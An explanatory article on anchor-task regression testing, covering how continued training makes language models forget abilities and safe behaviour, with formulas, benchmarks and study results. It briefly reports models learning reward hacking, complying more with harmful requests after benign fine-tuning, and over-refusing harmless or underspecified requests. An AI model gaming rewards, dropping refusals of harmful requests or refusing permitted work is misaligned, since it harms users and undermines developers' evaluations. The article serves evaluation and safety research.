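# Anchor-task regression: measuring what a language model forgets when its training continues

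## Forgetting and how a fixed test set detects it

Developers usually keep training a large language model after it works, using legal documents, newer text, or human judgements of its answers. Any of this training can make the model worse at things it did well before. It may lose accuracy in a language that the new data left out, or start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse. An anchor-task regression is a drop in the model's score on a fixed test given before and after such training. "Regression" here has its software meaning, something that used to work and no longer does, rather than its statistical one. The name is not standard. Researchers who make the same comparison often speak of retention or backward transfer, and engineers often speak of a regression suite.

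Continual training means further training of an already trained model in one or more rounds, called updates. Each update produces a new version of the model. Forgetting means the model does worse after an update on something it did well before, whether the ability is gone or only harder to bring out.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of weights, and many of the same ones contribute to both arithmetic and French. Training runs examples through the network, computes its error with a formula called the loss, and changes the weights to lower the loss. When all the examples are new, the loss includes only errors on new examples. A change that improves the new answers lowers the loss equally well whether it ruins the old answers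 or leaves them intact, so nothing in the procedure favours the harmless change.

French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes forgetting as movement through the space of all possible weight settings. The network first settles at a point that works for the old examples, then moves to one that works for the new examples and may be useless for the old. Even a small move can wreck earlier learning, because the space contains what French calls "weight cliffs". Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the effect in 1989. They trained a network on sums that include the number 1 until it got them all right, then trained it on sums that include the number 2. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, and soon to zero.

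In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrate forgetting in a simple network. They train it on one set of data until its predictions fit, and then on a second set alone. Its predictions for the first set go wrong. They then repeat the second stage with a penalty added to the loss, which grows as the network's predictions on the old data move away from what they were. The penalty measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With the penalty, the network keeps its old predictions and still fits the new data.

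The researchers also test a language model with two million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It learns four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: adding, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapses completely as it learns a new one. In another run, the researchers freeze a copy of the model before each new task, have the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mix these into the training data. With this technique, called replay, the forgetting disappears. The model and tasks are the same in both runs, so the collapse cannot be due to a lack of capacity in the network. The training data in the first run contained nothing that would raise the loss when the model's answers to the earlier tasks changed.

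Capacity does matter when a model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained a model of six million weights on about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, which brought it close to the limit of what it could store. When they then trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, even with the penalty. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Smaller training steps also reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more of them. Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million weights, so the findings about capacity may not fully apply to large ones. The main point held in the one test at the billion-weight scale, where a Llama model that learned the hardware language Verilog lost accuracy on general-knowledge questions, and the penalty prevented almost all of the loss.

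*RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model forgets more the further its outputs on the new task move from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This held for both training methods it compared. KL divergence can therefore help predict how much a model has forgotten, but it is a single number, so finding out which abilities have declined requires testing them.

Some forgetting is deliberate. Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations* that developers may want a model to drop outdated facts or harmful content. Definitions differ on whether this counts as forgetting. Marek and colleagues count any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, while Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, a framework for tracking such changes, count only systematic drift that does harm. The narrower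 definition suits a test that guards against losses, but it requires someone to judge which changes are harmful.

### The before-and-after measurement

The basic procedure is to score a model on the same test items before and after an update, then subtract one score from the other. If the prompts and scoring also stay the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the update.

The standard formulas come from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, give a network *T* tasks in sequence, each with its own test set, and test it on all of them after every task. Write $R_{i,j}$ for its accuracy on task *j* just after it has finished learning task *i*. Backward transfer is then

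$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right).$$

This measure averages, over every task except the last, the network's final score on the task minus its score just after learning it. The last task is excluded because no later training could have affected it. A positive value means that later learning helped the earlier tasks. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting.

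Suppose a network learns three tasks and scores as follows, in per cent:

| Tested after learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 74 | 75 | – |
| Task 3 | 70 | 73 | 78 |

Task 1's score fell from 80 to 70, a change of −10, and task 2's fell from 75 to 73, a change of −2. Backward transfer is the mean of these two changes, −6 points. The calculation doesn't use the 74 in the middle.

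In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used twenty tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A single network that saw each example once had a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes over each task's data, backward transfer was −40 points, so more practice on each new task did more damage to the old ones. When each task had its own small network, backward transfer was zero, as one would expect if shared weights cause the forgetting.

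Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer ignores everything between the first score and the last. Their forgetting measure starts from the best score the network ever had on a task before the latest round of training:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right).$$

A positive value of the forgetting measure means a loss. In the table above, the best earlier scores are 80 and 75, so the measure is 6 points, the same as backward transfer but with the opposite sign. The two measures differ in size when accuracy on a task rises before it falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The loss is 0.2 by backward transfer but 0.3 by the forgetting measure, which compares the final accuracy with the earlier peak of 0.8.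 A developer who updates a model many times must likewise choose whether to compare each new version with the previous one or with the best earlier one.

Both formulas are averages, so a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another. If task 2 had risen from 75 to 85, backward transfer would have been zero even though task 1 fell ten points. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text. They trained the models on one new subject at a time by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for good outputs. Scores on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by as much as 67% of their starting value. Science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, and the average over all the tests barely changed.

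### From a list of tasks to a whole model

The classical formulas need some adapting for language models. In the experiments behind them, researchers trained a network on a list of tasks, which determined what to test and when. A language model learns most of its abilities together, from an enormous mixture of text. There was no moment at which it had just finished learning French grammar, for example, so there is no $R_{i,i}$ to subtract. Testers instead have to choose the tasks themselves, since the training data do not come with a list. They score the model on each task just before the update and compare those scores with its scores afterward.

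A single score is also hard to interpret. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that facts are not interchangeable in the way that pictures of cats are in a recognition test, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare each model with its starting version item by item.

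Besides answering correctly, a language model also has to do things such as keep to a requested format, use tools, or stay consistent over a long conversation. Thede and colleagues argue that accuracy was a reasonable summary for early image classifiers, which researchers optimised for one measure, but is a poor one for language models. They trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model further on legal data. Relative to the original model, its score rose by 0.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval, but its multilingual robustness dropped by 16.4%, which the first two tests alone would not have shown.

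The before-and-after design does not require access to the weights or any knowledge of the training. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, usually without the step-by-step working requested in the prompt. As outsiders, the researchers could show that the behaviour had changed but not what OpenAI had done to change it.

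Developers now make the comparison part of training. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how a team at Thomson Reuters adapted a 397-billion-weight Qwen model to legal, tax and news work. They write that large models rarely forget suddenly and more often lose abilities slowly, which is hard to detect. They ran a reduced version of the CapTrack tests on successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and compared each with the original model. They name coding as the only area with mild forgetting. In their table of final results, the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, while the overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5. The table also shows a robustness benchmark falling from 66.7 to 60.3, although the average rose for the group of safety and values tests it belongs to.

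Another way to detect forgetting is to measure how much worse the model predicts text of the kind it originally learned from. Jin and Ren record this for each example as the rise in log perplexity, using OLMo-7B, whose training data, unlike most models', are public. This measure needs no answer key, but a model can predict old text slightly worse and still answer every question as before. *Replay on Demand* (2026) checks held-out general text and also runs ordinary tasks, with identical settings and prompts, on the base model and every updated one. It groups the tasks into four capabilities and counts a gain in any capability as zero, so an improvement in one cannot cancel a loss in another.

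The loss from an update can be small, but its size depends heavily on the update and on which abilities are tested. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in most widely used training pipelines, much less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared each of six models with the best of its versions trained on newer text. Average accuracy over thirteen tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model, but the models that had absorbed the most new facts lost the most on commonsense reasoning.

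### The terms for the parts of the test

An anchor task is a task whose items, prompts and scoring stay the same for every version of the model. Some anchor tasks are safety checks, which test a required behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, rather than a skill. All the anchor tasks together make up the anchor set. Testers compare the updated model with an earlier version, called the baseline.

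If the baseline answers 160 of an anchor task's 200 items correctly and the updated model answers 154, the score has fallen from 80% to 77%, an anchor-task regression of three percentage points. This could result from ten lost items, which the baseline answered correctly and the updated model did not, and four gained items, where the reverse happened. The regression is too large if it exceeds the tolerance, which is the largest fall on that task that the developer will accept in an update.

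The grader scores the answers and can be a program, a person or another language model. Grader drift occurs when a grader starts to score identical answers differently, and it will change the model's score even if the model has not changed. Testers can guard against this with a reference evaluator, a grader that they keep unchanged while the model changes. A reference-evaluator regression is a fall in the score that this grader gives to the model's answers to the same prompts.

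The word "anchor" also refers to methods that pull a model towards an older copy of itself during training. Kumar and colleagues run a frozen copy of the original model on a fixed set of inputs, which they too call an anchor set, and penalise the new model during training for predicting differently from the copy on those inputs. The inputs do not have to test anything, since strings of random tokens, once there were enough of them, protected the model as well as carefully chosen real examples did. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a "weight anchor", a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and the starting ones. Such anchors change the trained model, whereas an anchor task only measures it. A developer can use both, but not with the same material, because Kumar and colleagues warn that using the evaluation tests as training anchors invites contamination,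 in which the model has already been trained on the test, and reward hacking, in which it learns to score well without having the ability.

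## Choosing the anchor tasks

An anchor set can reveal losses only in the abilities it tests, so choosing the tasks starts with what the model's users need it to keep doing. The Qwen model that Thede and colleagues tuned on legal data looked unharmed on two standard tests, although it had become much less reliable across languages. Releasing it might have been the right decision for a law firm that works only in English, but a firm with clients in Thailand could have had a problem.

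### From required abilities to tasks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with the checks a team already does by hand before each release, along with its bug tracker and support queue. Anthropic wrote the guide for teams that build agents, systems in which a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. The team then has to turn each need it finds in these sources into a task with a clear score. Anthropic's criterion is that two experts in the field, working separately, should agree on whether an answer passes.

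Choosing anchor tasks is hard partly because a task's instructions can omit something its tests require. An audit of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. A competent agent could fail such a task. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes, to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader works.

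*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example from clinical research software, where users ask an assistant about visit windows, the periods in which trial participants have to attend. The test is a set of typical questions, each with facts that the answer must contain, such as the correct range of days. Experts supply these facts or take them from authoritative documents. After an update, the model may word its answer differently as long as it still includes the facts.

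Broad abilities usually need more than one score. *ReCatcher* (2025), a regression-testing method for models that write code, measures syntax errors, missing imports, running time and memory use separately. It found that a CodeLlama model tuned on Kotlin programming exercises had a 12.93% regression in syntax errors on Python problems, but only a 1.89% regression in missing imports. A single pass rate would have shown that the model had become worse at Python, but not that it was making more syntax errors.

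For other abilities, the anchor set needs some tasks where the model should use the ability and some where it should not. Anthropic found this when it built web search tests for Claude.ai. The model should search for today's weather but answer from memory when asked who founded Apple. If an anchor set contained only questions that need a search, a model that began to search for everything would keep a perfect score.

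Past failures belong in the anchor set because a later update can undo the fix. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with, since early changes to a product tend to have large effects. A mature product needs more and harder tasks to detect smaller effects. Zhou also turns successful attacks on the system into permanent test cases. But a past failure can serve as an anchor only once the baseline passes it, because a task the baseline fails can't reveal a regression.

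### Whether a task can register a fall

The same reasoning applies to difficulty in general. An item that the baseline always solves can show forgetting but not improvement, and the reverse is true of an item it never solves. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model that guesses among four options still gets about 25%. A baseline that scores 27% on such a test can lose only about two points before it reaches chance.

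Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what new things an agent can do, from regression evaluations, which check that it still handles everything it used to. Capability evaluations should start with a low pass rate, while regression evaluations should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, the task can move to regression testing. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a strong model fails in every one of many attempts is usually broken.

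A pass rate close to 100% has a cost, which item response theory makes visible. This theory, which comes from educational testing, describes the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b$ as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $a$, the item's discrimination, sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. Take $a=1$ and suppose that an update lowers the model's ability by one unit. On items that it used to solve 99% of the time, its pass rate falls only to 97%. On items that it solved 90% of the time the rate falls to 77%, and on items that it solved half the time it falls to 27%. Very easy items hardly react until the loss is large.

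*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to pick the most informative items for each model. An item's information about ability is $a^2p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of solving it. On the knowledge test MMLU, this method predicted results on a related test better than random selection did, and its scores fluctuated less between checkpoints, with fifty times fewer items. The study tested models during their initial training, when scores mostly rise, so it is unclear how well the method detects forgetting. The method also gives different items to different versions of a model, so a developer could not list lost and gained items. A developer could instead pick the items that are most informative for the baseline and give those same items to every later version.

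A model will often fail an item by chance if it solves that item half the time, so one such failure is weak evidence of forgetting. The model's answer is more worth reading when it fails an item that the baseline always solved. A set with both kinds of item can show small declines in the total score and still contain individual failures that are easy to interpret.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking the regression rate on previously solved tasks as well as the average score. The paper is about agents that modify themselves, where an update may happen without anyone planning it. In the earlier example, the updated model failed ten of the 160 items solved before the update, a regression rate of 6.25%, while the overall score fell by three points.

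Choosing items because the baseline solved them can also create a false alarm. Suppose a model solves each of 100 hard questions half the time. In one run it will pass about 50 of them. If a tester keeps those 50 as anchors, the same model will pass only about 25 of them in the next run, so its score will fall from 100% to about 50% without any update. Testers can avoid this by keeping only items that the baseline passes in several runs, or by running the baseline again after choosing the items.

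A set of tasks can have a sensible average difficulty and still have gaps in its range of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, placed the items of 25 popular benchmarks on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). In eight of them, at least a tenth of the scale contained no items. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has an empty stretch of 0.165. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model's performance changes only inside such a gap, the benchmark may not detect the change at all, however often one repeats the test. They were concerned with missed improvements, but the proof applies equally to losses. This is a worst case, because a loss that extends beyond the gap will still affect items on either side. They also had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill the gaps, and adding three new items per benchmark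 reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. For an anchor set, such items have to be added before the first baseline run.

Wrong answer keys can also hide a loss. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks that developers regarded as solved. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the apparent model failures. The reading tests, which included HotpotQA, had problems in up to 30% of their items. If a key is wrong, a model gains the item when it starts making the same mistake as the key and loses it when it corrects that mistake. Some real failures remained after the cleaning, so older, easy tests are still useful as anchors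 once corrected.

Even with correct answer keys, some tasks have scores that fluctuate too much to be useful. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, compared how much each benchmark's score differed between models with how much it varied between late checkpoints of a single model. It dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because models usually swung between favouring yes and favouring no. Averaging over more tasks does not always help. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), which developed this comparison, HellaSwag alone had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the average of a nine-task suite at every model size studied.

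### CapTrack as a worked example

CapTrack, a framework by Thede and colleagues, maps abilities to tasks on a large scale. It divides a model's behaviour into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Abilities tested | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, robustness | MMLU-Pro, MATH, HotpotQA, questions in other languages |
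| WILL | What the model does by default | Willingness to answer, completeness, style and length | HarmBench, ELI5, OASST1 |
| HOW | How the model carries out instructions | Following constraints, output format, tool use, long conversations, long documents, citations | IFEval, BFCL, LongBench-V2 |

The division matters because a model can fail the same task for different reasons. It may solve a sum correctly and put the answer in the wrong format, or know the answer and give only half of it. Thede and colleagues therefore reuse the same questions in several forms. They test school mathematics problems from GSM8K as written, rephrased, and with an instruction to answer in a strict data format. If the score drops only with the format instruction, the model can still do the mathematics.

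CapTrack contains 28 existing benchmarks and about 19,300 items. The benchmarks' listed sizes add up to only 14,541, presumably because the larger figure counts reworded and reformatted versions separately. To reduce computation, Thede and colleagues sampled the larger benchmarks, taking 1,000 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, for example. They kept 500 questions from BoolQ, the test that the *Olmo 3* team dropped. These decisions are partly compatible because the *Olmo 3* team examined unfinished base models, whereas CapTrack compares models that can already follow instructions. CapTrack also scores whether the supplied passage supports the answer.

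Results appear as relative change, the difference between the new and old scores divided by the old score. Thede and colleagues sort these changes into five levels. The last column below shows what each level means for a 500-item test on which the baseline solved 400 items.

| Level | Relative change | Lost items minus gained items |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above −1% | Fewer than 4 |
| Minor | −1% to −5% | 4 to 20 |
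| Moderate | −5% to −10% | 20 to 40 |
| Major | −10% to −20% | 40 to 80 |
| Catastrophic | Below −20% | More than 80 |

Relative change can differ greatly from the change in percentage points. A fall from 90% to 84% and a fall from 25% to 19% are both six points, but the relative changes are −6.7% (moderate) and −24% (catastrophic). Thede and colleagues acknowledge that using relative change makes models with high starting scores look more stable. In one of their medical tests, a small Gemma model's accuracy rose by 349.8%, which is possible only if it started at 22% or lower.

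The scale is also lenient towards tasks that the baseline almost always passes, the kind Anthropic recommends for regression testing. A fall from 98% to 96% counts as minor, even though the failure rate doubles. A developer who uses the scale should also look at the raw scores, and may want a stricter tolerance for these tasks.

### What CapTrack found in seven models

Thede and colleagues applied CapTrack to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion weights. They tuned the models on legal or medical data in two ways. Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer to each prompt, and preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two answers. For preference tuning they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures each change in the model's preferences against a frozen copy of the original and so discourages the model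 from moving far from it.

Instruction tuning lowered scores by about 12.7% on average, compared with 2.7% for DPO. Both used the same amount and mixture of data and the same learning rate, so the data alone are unlikely to explain the difference. In a smaller trial, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered scores by about 4% on average, with larger drops in the Llama model's ability to follow instructions and keep to a format.

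The families also differed. These are the average relative changes after instruction tuning on legal data:

| Ability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Completeness of answers | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Qwen looks safest here, but its multilingual robustness dropped. Llama's fell by up to 29.4%, while Gemma's was largely unaffected. A developer who switches to another model family therefore can't assume that the same abilities will be vulnerable. Smaller models forgot more about citing sources, but most abilities showed no consistent trend with model size. General-purpose training data isn't a reason to test less, because replacing the legal data with a general mixture reduced some losses and increased others.

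Several of these changes are not clearly harmful. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points, and a developer may have trained the model to give them. For tasks that measure style, evaluators need to decide in advance which direction counts as worse. The same applies to CapTrack's refusal results, which belong with the safety checks. Recovered scores also need careful interpretation. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO after instruction tuning, Llama's loss on instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, but they caution that some recoveries could be superficial, for example if a model pads its answers.

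### How many tasks to include

The argument for a broad set of anchor tasks is that different abilities decline separately. Thede and colleagues correlated the changes in each pair of CapTrack's measures. The correlation was below 0.3 in absolute value for 67% of the pairs and high for only 5%. This suggests that a developer could not drop most of the measures and infer them from the rest. Some of this independence may be noise, however, because random fluctuation also weakens correlations.

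A broader set of anchor tasks takes more computing time to run. The main CapTrack experiments took about 47,000 GPU-hours, although this includes training the models. Sampling fewer items per benchmark reduces the computing time but makes each score less certain. After measuring the noise in its tests, *Olmo 3* replaced samples of 1,000 items with full test sets where possible.

More measures also mean more false alarms. CapTrack has 52 measures. If each had a 5% chance of signalling a drop in a model that had not changed, a tester would see 2.6 false alarms per update on average. If the false alarms were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. Corrections for multiple tests can reduce false alarms, but they also make real drops harder to detect. A task whose result would never affect the decision on an update worsens this trade-off without any benefit.

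For regulated products, Zhou recommends keeping a compact, frozen suite of core workflows and previously observed failures. The suite draws on tests of factual accuracy, policy, privacy and bias. It runs automatically whenever there is a change to the model version, the prompts, the method of retrieving documents for the assistant's answers, or a major part of the document collection. Zhou would test most deeply where a mistake has serious consequences, such as guidance that influences clinical work, and less deeply for features that are only convenient. Zhou bases the proposal on earlier literature and experience with one assistant, and does not measure how many losses a compact suite misses compared with a broad one.

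In the Qwen example, a compact suite would have missed the multilingual loss if nobody had listed Thai or Swahili as a core workflow, because it would have contained no items in those languages. A team can run a compact suite after every change, and its failures are easy to act on because each item represents something users need. A broad set like CapTrack is better suited to major updates, or to the first time a team tunes an unfamiliar model. When it reveals a loss that matters to users, the team can add some of the lost items to the compact suite once a corrected model passes them again.

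## Choosing the safety checks

A model can lose safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a robbery, while its skills improve. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on problems they generate themselves. This training raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's coding score from 61.2 to 65.5 and its mathematics score from 39.2 to 44.7, but its resistance to reward hacking fell from 61.0% to 34.1%. Attacks meant to draw out harmful content succeeded less often, so a check on harmful requests alone would have shown an improvement in safety. Better code does not make up for harm caused by the lost behaviour, so safety scores and skill scores should not be averaged together.

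*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that safety training is stored in the same weights that later updates change. Developers have usually done this training last, so no further training disturbed it. Subramani, Arike and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. Their post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual training removes this advantage, and that tests run before release then reveal less about the model people end up using.

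### Safety loss under harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a customer could unintentionally weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

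| Model | Training data | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every dataset. A safety check that covered only violence, for example, could have missed much of the damage.

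Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the problem as ordinary forgetting, with safety as the first task and the customer's data as the second. They began with LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. They taught each model to be safe with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that merely looked harmful. Then they tuned it on a new task and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. They give the rates before tuning only in a chart, in which LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B both start lower. These are LLaMA2-7B's rates afterwards:

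| New task | Training examples | Unsafe answers after ordinary tuning | Unsafe answers after tuning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5,000 | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Python code | 10,000 | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5,000 | 6.2% | 0.7% |

The last column is for a form of replay that mixes in a few hundred safety examples and trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them. This lowered the score on each new task by less than three points, so the model could learn the new tasks without losing the safe behaviour.

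Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. Three contain general instructions, and the other two contain mathematics or medical questions. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The table gives this share for four of the models, over three training runs with each dataset.

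| Model | Before | After instruction data | After mathematics or medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Mathematics data were nearly harmless in the experiments by Cao and colleagues but did the most damage in those by Alssum and colleagues. Two differences in method may explain this. Cao and colleagues started from finished chat models, whose makers had presumably given them far more than 10,000 examples of safety training. They also trained on 1,600 examples once, whereas Alssum and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples three times. One exception in the experiments by Cao and colleagues was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

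*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) draws on earlier research for one explanation of the damage: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Instruction data could easily undo this, because it trains the model to start helping at once.

A developer can't predict from the dataset alone how much safety a model will lose. Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. Compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore has to run the safety checks again.

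### The order of training and biased forgetting

Language models might forget safety training especially easily, or they might forget it only because it usually comes first. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* by tuning LLaMA-2 7B on a safety task and then a skill task, and also in the reverse order. The three skill tasks were a science quiz (ARC) and two tests of common sense (CQA and CQA2). Two of the three safety tasks were also quizzes. In ToxiGenQA the model classifies statements about social groups as toxic or not, and in BBQ it answers questions that invite a stereotype. In the third, SaFeRDialogues, it has to respond gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark.

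Each cell below gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on the safety task when the safety task came first, followed by the points lost on the skill task when the skill task came first. A negative number is a gain.

| Safety task | Paired with ARC | Paired with CQA | Paired with CQA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 6.9 / 0.1 | 4.0 / −0.1 | 38.1 / 9.3 |
| BBQ | 43.5 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 13.5 / 7.4 |
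| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, by an average of 17.9 points against 3.8 for the skill task. Position alone can't account for that. Ung and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the loss around the weights $\theta_A$ that the model reaches after the first task. If the second task moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the first task's loss $L_A$ rises by approximately

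$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$ at $\theta_A$, describes how sharply the loss curves there. The sharper the curve, the more damage a given movement can do. ToxiGenQA and BBQ ended in much sharper places than the skill tasks, and SaFeRDialogues, which the model forgot least, did not. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, although with only six tasks this is suggestive at best.

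Some of the largest losses may have more to do with format than with safety. After training on CQA2, the model's accuracy on ToxiGenQA was 53%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing. Both tasks offer two possible answers, and Ung and colleagues note that such similarities between tasks affect their results. Quizzes like ToxiGenQA also test whether a model recognises toxic or biased statements, not whether it produces them, so an anchor set needs checks on the text the model generates as well.

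An average over a safety task can hide a larger loss for one group of people. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting for a group *g* as

$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{A,g}=\text{Forgetting}_{A,g}-\text{Forgetting}_{A},$$

the points lost on items about that group minus the points lost on the whole task. The largest value was 10.1, for ToxiGenQA followed by CQA2. The average loss there was 38 points, so accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by about 48.

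On ToxiGenQA, forgetting was greatest for statements about Muslims, whichever skill task came second, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were also among the five most affected of 13 groups. On BBQ, age and disability were always among the four most affected of nine categories, while religion was always among the four least affected. A group's vulnerability therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so one dataset isn't enough to decide which groups to watch.

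Reporting scores by group requires many more items. If a 300-item check covers 13 groups equally, each group has about 23 items, and one lost item lowers its score by more than four points. Some group will always come out worst, even when the update affected all of them equally. If the same group comes out worst after several updates, that is better evidence of a real disparity than one large gap.

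### Refusing too little and too much

Like the web search tests, refusal checks need two kinds of cases: harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. Some of the harmless requests should look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

A safety check made only of harmful requests would miss a rise in refusals of other requests. Using CapTrack, Thede and colleagues found that after preference tuning on legal data, Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often and Qwen models 1.1% less often. They also found that instruction tuning reduced compliance with underspecified requests, which leave out information the model needs. Compliance fell by 17.5% in Llama models and by 54.9% in Gemma models, which increasingly refused instead.

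Thede and colleagues count the fall in compliance as forgetting, but whether it is forgetting depends on the request. If someone asks for the deadline to file an appeal without naming the court, asking which court is a better answer than guessing, but a flat refusal is not. Whoever writes such an item should state in advance whether the model should answer, ask or decline.

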